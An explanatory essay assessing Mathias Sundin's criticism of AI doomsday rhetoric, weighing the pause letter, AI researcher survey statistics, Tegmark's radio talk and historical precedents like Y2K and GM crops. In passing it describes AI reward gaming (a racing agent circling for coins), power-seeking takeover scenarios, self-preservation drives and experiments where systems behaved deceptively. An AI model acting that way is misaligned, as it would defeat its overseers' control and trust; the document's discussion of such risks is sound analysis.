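# Mathias Sundin's critique of existential-risk rhetoric about AI

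## Who is Mathias Sundin, and what does he object to?

Mathias Sundin (born 1978) is a Swedish writer, speaker and former member of parliament who edits Warp News, an online publication devoted to what he calls "fact-based optimistic news". Since 2023 he has argued against public warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) may wipe out humanity. He calls such warnings doomsday rhetoric and says they mislead the public, invite bad regulation and put people off a technology they would gain from using. He does not oppose safety work on AI as such, which makes it harder to say where he disagrees with the people he criticises.

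Sundin sat in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, for the Liberal Party. He was a substitute from May to December 2012 and served a full term for Östergötland County from September 2014 to September 2018, first on the Committee on the Constitution and then on the Committee on Taxation (Sveriges riksdag, *Mathias Sundin (Lib)*). In *The Fifth Acceleration*, an autumn 2025 episode of the AIAW Podcast, a Swedish programme about AI, he said he had taken on technology policy because nobody else in politics seemed interested in it, and that the entrepreneurs and scientists he met along the way made him optimistic. He said he had also started complaining a lot about people who complain, so he left politics and founded the Warp Institute, a foundation meant as a community for people who "are moving things forward". Warp News grew out of it in about 2020. He has since served on the Swedish government's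 AI Commission.

Sundin's view of AI follows from his more general view of the news. He calls himself an "angry optimist". He is optimistic because of writers such as Hans Rosling and Steven Pinker, who collected long-run data on falling poverty and rising education, and angry that so few people know of these trends, for which he puts much of the blame on the news media. On the AIAW Podcast he said that news skews negative because alarming headlines sell and because journalists learn that their job is to describe problems. He includes himself among the people this has misled. At a recent event he told the audience to expect gloom from the next speaker, a former finance minister, who instead explained that the world economy was doing better than newspaper readers think.

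Sundin also argues that campaigning organisations have no incentive to announce that the problem they were founded to solve has shrunk, and that reporters should question them about it. He made this point about campaigners in general. It would apply to groups that warn about AI only if the danger from AI were small or shrinking, which is disputed. Sundin has a financial stake too, since Warp News is funded by paying supporters and by the talks he gives.

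He has written two books on the subject. *The Centaur's Edge* takes its title from a common name for a person who works with a machine. *The Fifth Acceleration* places AI in the long history of human progress. In Sundin's account, that progress began some three million years ago with the first conscious idea and has sped up suddenly only a few times since, most recently when modern science and democracy gave people the freedom to think and test ideas. He sees AI as the next such jump. Anyone who believes this will think that delaying AI forgoes large benefits, which helps explain Sundin's disagreement with advocates of a pause.

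### Existential risk and the pause letter

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who speak of existential risk from AI usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across all relevant tasks. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on the topic and describe the central worry as power-seeking systems seizing control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole.

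The worry applies even to a machine without malice, because a computer system pursues the objective its designers wrote down, which may differ from the one they intended. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the example of an AI that is told to maximise its score in a racing game and drives in circles collecting coins without ever finishing the course. The fear is that a far more capable system, with influence outside a game, could pursue a flawed objective in ways that people could neither foresee nor stop.

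Risk analysts normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Bareis and colleagues point out that existential risks fit this method poorly because they are both speculative and all-encompassing. The loss is also so large that a low probability can seem like enough. James Koppel, a software researcher, told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason not to pursue powerful AI.

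Such ideas had circulated among specialists for years before they reached a mass audience with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and known as the pause letter. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, oversight of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic content and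 liability for harm. They said they were not seeking a pause in AI development in general.

The case for all this rests on four questions. Two concern propaganda and the automation of jobs. The other two are whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, although "existential risk" appears in the titles of two works in its notes.

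The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Kahn (2023) reported on it for *Fortune* on 29 March. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute listed Yoshua Bengio first among the prominent signatories. He is a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited computer scientists alive. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute's own page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The institute's figure is probably safer to use.

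### The counter-letter

Sundin answered with an open letter, "Pause AI Doomster Pessimism", written with WALL-Y, an AI bot he had built for Warp News. It parodies the form of the original letter, whose signatories had asked for six months without training larger models. Sundin asked instead for six months without doomsday thinking, then listed five benefits of AI.

The list points to a real gap in the pause letter. The letter promises a "flourishing future with AI" and a long "AI summer" in which society would reap the rewards, but it doesn't name any of those rewards. Because it does name specific dangers, a reader who knew nothing else about AI would come away with a much clearer idea of what might go wrong than of what the technology is for. Sundin makes the same complaint about news in general.

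His choice of a bot as co-author also fits the message. By 2025 Sundin was using the bot to turn press releases and other articles into short news items. He said on the AIAW Podcast that each item had once taken him about two hours to write, translate, illustrate and publish. The first version of the bot cut this to perhaps 30 minutes, he said, and he now needed 10 to 15.

More surprisingly, Sundin endorsed one of the pause letter's demands, shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which the six-month pause was meant to produce. The title of his counter-letter alone is therefore a poor guide to his views. He and the pause letter's signatories agree that developers should work out common safety rules, but they disagree about whether training has to stop in the meantime and how to talk to the public while the work goes on. The disagreement about stopping is large. The signatories wanted powerful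 systems built "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Protocols without a halt let developers continue while the evidence comes in.

### The column and the speech

No pause followed. Six months after the letter, Sundin argued in a column that its real success had been to bring human extinction to the top of the political agenda. His main evidence was a speech that Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, had just given to the European Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*.

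The speech, given on 13 September 2023, does contain what Sundin found in it. After saying that AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and help against climate change, von der Leyen told the parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats". She then quoted a warning she attributed to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The sentence goes on to rank this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It was remarkable that the head of the EU's executive read those words in her main speech of the year, and Sundin was right to notice it.

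His claim about the cause was weaker. The sentence matches the statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) word for word and does not come from the pause letter. The San Francisco non-profit issued the release on 30 May, about ten weeks after the letter. Bareis and colleagues trace the passage to the same source. The Center's one-sentence statement mentions extinction outright but, unlike the letter, does not demand a halt. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head laboratories that the letter had asked to stop. A politician who wanted an authoritative quotation had good reason to prefer a warning from the people building the technology.

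The pause letter probably still deserves some of the credit. Some of the same people, including Bengio and the textbook author Stuart Russell, signed both the letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec called the public reaction to the letter "explosive" and thought it had helped to make the risks of AI almost as mainstream as AI itself. The Center's statement might have drawn less notice without that preparation, but such a change in the climate of opinion is hard to test. In its announcement, the Center did not mention the letter and instead cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. A fair version of Sundin's claim would be that the letter made the public more receptive to warnings about AI, and that a different text, with different backers, benefited from this.

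Sundin also overstated how far extinction had risen on the political agenda. Von der Leyen gave it one quoted sentence in a long address that also covered climate policy, farming, inflation and Chinese electric cars. She then made fairly ordinary proposals: quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, an international panel to assess AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one for climate science, and access to European supercomputers for AI start-ups. She did not ask for a pause. Her "number one priority" was that AI should develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". Still, a leading politician could now mention extinction without embarrassment, which was a considerable change from a year earlier.

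### What the signatories wanted

Counting the growing attention to extinction as a success for the pause letter implies that its signatories cared less about the six-month pause than about getting politicians to take the end of humanity seriously. Some direct evidence about their motives comes from Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who emailed 143 early signatories for a course project. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

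The interviews support Sundin on the pause itself. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month halt when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Some signed without agreeing with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents wanted to draw attention to the issue. Several hoped to alert regulators, others to give companies an excuse for caution, and one said he would be happy with more public awareness of the risks even if the moratorium failed.

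A large majority of the respondents, however, did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter hint at. Struckman and Kupiec found them much more worried about misinformation, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Vardi told the pair, "Doomsday is not upon us." Koppel, with his 1% argument, was in a minority. If these respondents are typical, most early signatories wanted politicians to hear a different message from the one Sundin says the letter got across.

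The respondents may not be typical of everyone who signed. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and the students had deliberately written to nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection. People who replied may also differ from those who did not, and this nonresponse bias could skew the results in either direction. The respondents signed in the first wave, by personal invitation, and may have little in common with the tens of thousands who added their names later.

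Struckman and Kupiec report that Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, which drafted the letter, did see a significant existential risk in the way AI was developing. Sundin's account of the motives fits them reasonably well. It fits the professors and engineers who signed much less well, so he cannot assume that every signatory feared doomsday. But the difference is also awkward for the letter's supporters, because the expert names gave it much of its authority, and many readers must have assumed that the experts shared the worst fears it expressed. A critic who complains that the public received a more frightening picture than the experts held can find support in these interviews. Sundin cannot make the same complaint about the Center's statement, whose signatories put their names to the word "extinction" and very little else.

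### Three claims

Sundin's case against doomsday rhetoric contains three claims, which he tends to make together and which need different kinds of evidence.

Sundin's first objection is that the people he calls doomsayers tell the public AI is going to kill everyone, when nobody knows that. He has made this charge most forcefully against a radio talk by Tegmark. His second is that frightened politicians write bad laws, as he has argued in the newspaper *Expressen*, and that fear of extinction is about the worst frame of mind in which to regulate a new technology. His third is that pessimism does damage even if no law changes, because people who are afraid of AI do not learn to use it and so miss what it could do for them.

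## Do the warnings misstate the evidence?

Sundin's two main examples of advocates misinforming the public both involve Tegmark. One is a statistic about AI researchers' beliefs, which Tegmark repeated in *Time*. The other is a talk Tegmark gave on Swedish radio in August 2023.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Sundin disputes the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The statistic spread more widely in 2023, when the technology critic Tristan Harris made it the main argument of a popular talk. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), written for Warp News, Sundin traced the statistic to its source and called it wrong. He refers readers to a fact-check of the same claim by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

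The source was the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. In one question, it asked how likely it was that human inability to control future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Sundin pointed out that only 162 people answered this question, and that 81 of them put the probability at 10% or more. He divided 162 by 4,271 to get a response rate of 4%, and argued that nobody should draw far-reaching conclusions from that.

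He also accused Harris and Tegmark of picking the more alarming of two similar questions. AI Impacts had 149 answers to a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind. The median answer to that question was 5%, compared with 10% for the one Harris and Tegmark used.

Sundin's third objection was that both questions dealt only with dangers. For another question, 559 respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 50 points to the two good outcomes and 31 to the two bad ones. "Extremely good" got 24 points, and "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, got 14. Sundin joked that one might as well announce a 50% chance of paradise. He is right that respondents gave more weight to good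 outcomes than to bad ones, and a reader could not tell this from Tegmark's sentence.

But the same answers also support Tegmark. AI Impacts reports that 48% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, a figure Sundin leaves out. That figure is close to the statistic he was attacking and comes from more than three times as many people.

Tegmark's sentence has another fault, which Sundin doesn't dwell on. It mentions only extinction, but the respondents were estimating the chance of extinction *or* permanent disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in *FAQ* (2025) that nobody knows how the respondents divided their probability between the two. Some of them wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and she accepts that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

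### Why 4% is the wrong response rate

AI Impacts did not ask every participant the control question. To keep the questionnaire short, it gave each participant a random selection of questions, and those who got an extinction question saw only one of its two versions. Grace mentioned the randomisation in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), her summary of the results, so this was public when Sundin wrote. She has since admitted that the 2022 write-up was terse and may have contributed to misunderstandings.

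Sundin's 4% therefore counts several hundred willing participants as if they had declined to answer. Leaving people out at random makes a sample smaller but doesn't bias it towards any opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 survey and its successor, reports that 536 of the 738 participants finished the 2022 survey and that over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. A better estimate from these figures is that roughly 12% of the people contacted would have answered whichever extinction question they were given. That is still low, but it is three times Sundin's figure.

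The random allocation also explains why the median was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI but 5% for extinction from AI in general. These figures seem inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. Grace says that different people answered the two questions and that opinion was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a small difference between the groups could move the median from one to the other.

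One point in Sundin's favour is that more than a quarter of participants in the 2022 survey did not finish it. If unworried researchers were more likely to quit than worried ones, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. Grace's later assurance that hardly anyone drops out is based on the 2023 survey, which 95% of participants finished.

### Sampling error and nonresponse

Tegmark defended the statistic against Sundin by citing a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That figure is correct as a standard error, which for a share close to one half is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of answers. With 162 answers, this gives 50 / 12.7, or 3.9. Pollsters usually quote a margin about twice as wide, which covers 95% of random samples and would put the share somewhere between 42% and 58%. A sample of 162 is therefore large enough to support "about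 half", provided that it is a random sample of AI researchers.

How well the survey represents everyone contacted depends on the people who did not reply, and the margin-of-error formula takes no account of them. Suppose that half of the 17% who replied gave a figure of 10% or more, but only 30% of the other 83% would have done so. The true share among everyone contacted would be 0.17 × 50 + 0.83 × 30, or about 33%. If 70% of those who did not reply would have given such a figure, the true share would be about 67%. Ten times as many answers at the same response rate would shrink the standard error to 1.2 points but leave both results unchanged. Tegmark's margin therefore answers an objection about the size of the sample, but not Sundin's better objection about who was in it.

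Heavy nonresponse also counts against Sundin's headline, which begins with a flat "No". If it prevents the survey from showing that half of researchers see a 10% risk, it equally prevents anyone from concluding that they don't. Sundin softened his position on the headline somewhat in his exchange with Tegmark. He is more careful in the body of the article, where he calls the survey one data point among many, which people should neither ignore nor make central to their argument.

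Selection can distort answers to this kind of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event on existential risk answered an almost identical question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers asked in 2023. But people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are an extreme case, and the researchers' invitation did not mention risk.

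### The larger survey of 2023

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two. 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. Each participant again received one randomly chosen extinction question, now from a set of three, and nearly everyone also answered the question about good and bad outcomes.

| Question | 2022: answers and median | 2023: answers and median | Share answering 10% or more in 2023 |
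|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149; 5% | 1,321; 5% | 47% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 162; 10% | 661; 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 655; 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559; 5% | 2,704; 5% | 38% |

The control question produced almost the same result with four times as many answers, so it is hard to dismiss the 2022 figure as a fluke of a small sample. Sundin was right that Harris and Tegmark had quoted the highest number available, since the other questions gave shares between 38% and 47%. However, the choice mattered less than he implied. Although a median of 10% is twice a median of 5%, the shares behind those two medians in 2023 were 51% and 47%. "Between two fifths and a half of the researchers who replied" would be an accurate summary and would still be concerning.

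The survey also supports Sundin's complaint about one-sidedness. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and more than half thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But nearly half of those who leaned towards a good outcome gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

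Nonresponse remains the main weakness. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the fact-check), told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues have some evidence against the concern about junior people, since they found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

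To check whether fear of extinction had drawn people to the survey, Grace looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Such people are unlikely to have taken part for that reason. Their median estimate was also 5%. She found that some groups replied less often than others, but this did not bias the results in a single direction. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often than average, and they gave higher estimates of the risk.

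These checks make it unlikely that alarmed volunteers produced the 5% median. They give less support to Tegmark's claim, which concerns the share of researchers at or above 10%. That share is so close to half that even a modest bias of this kind would mean the true share is clearly below half.

### Other surveys, other questions

Sundin could find more support in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and job losses all ranked higher, and 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to how AI Impacts frames its questions. They argue that asking researchers for the probability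 of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

The 3% figure is compatible with the earlier results. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance of happening some day may well worry more about fraud next year, and O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control, another 4%, in a separate category. Their response rate is no better. They report 7.6%, but this counts everyone who opened the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%, the rate Sundin considered too low for far-reaching conclusions. This 4% is the actual response rate, whereas Sundin's came from a question that only some participants saw.

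Estimates also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues cite Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. In the same research, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of very improbable events. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, but she accepts that their forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable.

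Sundin had made a related point in 2023 about an analogy often attached to the statistic: would you board an aeroplane if half of its engineers saw a 10% risk of a crash? He replied that there was no aeroplane and no blueprint for one, and that asking AI researchers about superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a good objection to treating 10% as an engineering estimate. It applies equally to the quarter of respondents in 2022 who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, because they had no blueprint either. Researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a shorter timescale than the comparison suggests. They saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, whereas the first jumbo jet flew 66 years after the Wright brothers did. A year earlier the researchers' estimate had been 2060. That 13-year shift is a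 reason to distrust the dates, but it hardly justifies assuming that there is plenty of time.

Grace makes a smaller claim for the surveys, which seems right. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The answers show that this is false and that the worry deserves proper investigation, even if the percentages are rough guesses.

The 2023 survey is still the usual reference point. Grace ran another round in 2024, but its results were not yet out when she wrote in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared 241 AI models with a human benchmark, the 1,321 answers from 2023. The same month, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing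 or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have moved a long way, although the two questions differ and neither measures how likely researchers think extinction is.

### Tegmark's radio talk

On 1 August 2023 Tegmark presented an edition of *Sommar*, a Swedish public radio programme. Early in the talk he said that the AI "we're trying to build will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin quoted this the following year in an article for the online magazine Quillette, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, and commented that there were "no ifs or buts" and no mention of a 10% risk, "just the promise of certain doom".

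Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who shares Tegmark's concerns, replied in March 2024. In *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, he accepts that the quotation is authentic and the translation fine, but objects to Sundin's interpretation of it. The Swedish word Tegmark used, "antagligen", normally expresses uncertainty, as does "probably" in English. The passage also contains "I guess" and "I believe", so Sundin's own quotation is enough to refute "certain doom".

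The rest of the talk makes the gloss look worse. Less than half a minute after the quoted words, Tegmark asked what people could do today to change direction towards a more hopeful future. He then compared humanity to a child who cycles over a precipice despite repeated warnings, and said that if we avoid it, "our future can become so much better than our past". Near the end of the hour, he described a superintelligence under human control that would quickly find cures for all diseases, lift everyone out of poverty and stabilise the climate. He said his activism came partly from a wish to preserve these possibilities.

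Tegmark's forecast was therefore conditional. He said that humanity would probably die out if AI development continued on its present course, but that the future could be splendid if people changed course. Sundin reported the first half as if it were the whole forecast. The omission matters more because he faults others for leaving out the benefits of AI, and Tegmark had described the benefits of superintelligence at some length.

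The quoted sentence is still extreme, despite the hopeful passages. "Probably" means more likely than not, but by Sundin's own count, only 50 of the 559 researchers who answered the 2022 question (9%) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher. The comparison is imperfect because their estimates covered every course that AI development might take, including safer ones. But a listener who took Tegmark's forecast for the usual view among AI researchers would have been badly mistaken. Sundin had the figures to make this criticism but made a weaker one. It is also a little odd that he faulted Tegmark for not mentioning a 10% risk, after faulting him the year before for mentioning one.

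Häggström also overstates his case. He accuses Sundin of lying, and of gambling that Quillette's readers would not know enough Swedish to check. The talk shows that Sundin's summary is false, but not that he knew it was. In a comment below the post, Häggström places Sundin among accelerationists who want to speed up AI no matter what, without any thought for safety. That is hard to reconcile with Sundin's answer to the pause letter, in which he supported shared safety protocols.

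Häggström had already written a newspaper op-ed and two blog posts about Sundin's work in 2023, and that December the two argued by email over Häggström's thought experiment about Lex Luthor, the villain of the Superman comics. Häggström complains that Sundin went on to "grossly misrepresent" its point in Quillette despite that exchange. His reply doesn't restate the thought experiment or explain what Sundin got wrong, so readers have much less evidence for judging this complaint than for judging his case about the radio talk, for which he supplies the Swedish text and the time of each passage.

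## Does fear of extinction lead to bad regulation?

Sundin argued in a 2023 op-ed for *Expressen* that earlier panics about new technology, such as those over the millennium bug and genetically modified crops, had been expensive. AI itself, he wrote, had caused "very few actual problems". He also argued that rules would slow progress and that nobody yet knew what to regulate.

Sundin's example of a good rule is the seat belt requirement. Cars killed and injured people in numbers that anyone could count, and legislators then required a device that addressed that harm. In Sundin's view, extinction from AI is different because the evidence for it is "zero". The parts of his argument are independent. Legislators might not know what to regulate even if both precedents are bad ones.

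### The millennium bug

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, which meant many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion to $500 billion finding and correcting this fault, known as Y2K. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, either because the danger had been false or because the repairs had worked.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes a good case for Sundin's reading. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger before the date change, looked at the places that had prepared least. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, yet Italy had no more trouble than Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion. Schools and small firms that had done nothing reopened with few problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that most organisations should have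 waited and repaired whatever broke. He makes an exception for a few critical systems that had to run without interruption.

He also explains why hardly anyone chose to wait. A manager who recommended full repairs risked nothing, because a quiet New Year would look like success, but one who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure. Sundin could make the same argument about politicians and AI.

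In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) defends the repairs. He led Y2K services for the consultants Deloitte & Touche, so he has a reputation to protect, but he cites specific faults. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor computers forward to 1 January 2000 and the reactor shut down. Some faults survived the repairs, including one in a program used in nine British hospitals. From January 2000 it miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

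Thomas also responds to the Italian example. He argues that countries that started late benefited from equipment that suppliers had already corrected and from software tools that had cut the cost of repairs to pennies per line of code. He also quotes estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how much a country depends on computers, but half the American rate is much more than the "little or nothing" that Quiggin attributes to European countries.

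The frightening Y2K forecasts were still badly wrong. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that experts had expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in late 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. But the committee judged that what people knew in 1998 and early 1999 justified the American effort, which cost about $100 billion.

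So the Y2K bug was real, but the predicted collapse of society did not happen. Some of the money was surely wasted, though nobody seems to have worked out how much. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat "to some extent". He blames consultants and headline seekers, but adds that some exaggeration was needed to get attention. Sundin would refuse to accept that excuse from people who warn about AI. Y2K was also much easier to investigate than superintelligence, because engineers knew the fault and the date, and could move a clock forward to see what happened.

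### Genetically modified crops

According to Sundin, an open letter from scientists in January 2000 led to an EU moratorium on GM crops. The *Open Letter from World Scientists to All Governments* (2000), signed by 240 people from 32 countries, did ask governments to suspend all releases of GM crops for at least five years. But the letter is dated 2 January 2000, after the EU moratorium had begun.

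The EU had approved no new GM product since 1998. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and traceability. Seven more, including Sweden, said they would authorise no GM product until it was shown to do no harm to health or the environment. A Danish parliamentary paper, *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), reproduces both declarations. A World Trade Organization panel later dated the moratorium from June 1999, according to the US trade representative's account of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

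The letter therefore cannot have caused the freeze. Sundin could instead cite an earlier statement that made much the same demands. The campaigners launched it in February 1999, four months before the declarations, and it may have contributed to the freeze, although some member states had been banning individual products since 1997. The ministers did not mention scientists' warnings, but they wrote about public concern and the need to restore confidence, which supports Sundin's broader claim that alarm drove the policy.

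The evidence supports his view of the science. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe to eat than other food. The WTO panel found that the national bans did not rest on proper risk assessments and that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute. This ruling concerned procedure, and the panel rejected many of the other complaints against the EU.

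Golden Rice is the usual example of the harm such opposition does. Scientists engineered it to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, for regions where a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to stop campaigning against it (Physics Today, *More than 100 Nobel laureates call for end to opposition of GMOs*, 2016). In their letter, reproduced by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT) in *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture GMOs*, they ask how many poor people must die before the world considers this a "crime against humanity", which is itself rather alarming rhetoric. The EU's freeze did not apply to rice fields in Asia, so it is not solely to blame for the delay to Golden Rice. But opponents have stopped the crop by legal means at least once, when a Philippine court halted commercial growing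 in 2024 after a petition by Greenpeace and others.

Sundin could have drawn a better lesson from the dates, which is that a temporary suspension can last for years. The five governments presented theirs as a stopgap until new rules were ready. The next approval, for a pest-resistant sweetcorn, came in May 2004, and Scott describes it in *Euro GM moratorium ends* as the first since mid-1998. This gives readers of the pause letter reason to doubt that the proposed pause would have ended after six months. The seven governments' condition was also impossible to meet, because nobody can demonstrate the complete absence of harm. A demand that AI be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" could be almost as hard to satisfy.

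### Arguing from past false alarms

Scott Alexander attacked this style of argument in a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*. He was responding to a widely read thread about old fears of coffee, not to Sundin. The argument is that people once worried about something and nothing happened, so the worry about AI is also mistaken. Alexander replies that people have also worried too little, about tobacco and leaded petrol for example, and that many died as a result. He argues that anyone who infers safety from past panics has to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done this or could.

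Alexander adds that one example from a fair survey of past worries would be weak evidence, but an example picked by someone looking for false alarms is almost no evidence at all. He admits that the same flaw affects a story from his own side that he once found persuasive. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

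The objection defeats Sundin's precedents if he offers them as evidence that AI is safe. It is much weaker if he offers them as evidence that precautions can be expensive and hard to undo. The GM freeze is good evidence of that, whether or not AI is dangerous. A fair account would also include the harm caused by acting too late, as happened with tobacco and lead.

### Waiting for measured harm

The seat-belt test is sensible for most of what AI does. If an automated system rejects qualified job applicants, someone can count the rejections and a legislator can respond. Quiggin recommended much the same approach for Y2K. Like him, Sundin needs an exception for intolerable failures such as extinction, because legislators could not respond afterwards.

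Sundin is right that the evidence for extinction is "zero" if only recorded harm counts, since no AI has wiped out a species. Häggström's case in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) is partly theoretical. He argues that almost any goal would give a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. He also cites experiments in which current systems behaved deceptively despite their developers' efforts. Sundin could not have known of most of these in 2023, because they date from 2024 or later. The experiments support one step in the argument, that developers cannot yet reliably control what their systems aim for, but they don't show that a system could defeat humanity.

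Häggström's main reply to people who want to continue developing AI despite the risk is a thought experiment. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks AI companies should refuse a similar gamble with eight billion lives. He acknowledges that advanced AI promises far more than five saved minutes, but notes that the possible loss is also far greater and that the driver at least asked the passengers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, which Häggström counts as a further reason for restraint.

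Sundin would presumably start with that last difference, because the taxi passenger knows the risk, while the dispute about AI is over how large the risk is. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, but his main argument is that developers should show that the risk is small before they release a system. Sundin wants the critics to show harm first. No thought experiment can settle which of them is right, though the taxi example shows that "probably fine" is a poor standard when everyone's life is at stake.

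Häggström also warns against applying a tolerable level of risk to each product separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for continued AI development as a whole. If each new model carried that risk independently, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. OpenAI released GPT-5, the model Häggström was writing about, the day after the date on his paper, and no catastrophe followed. That is weak evidence either way, because even a release with a 1% risk of catastrophe would have a 99% chance of avoiding one.

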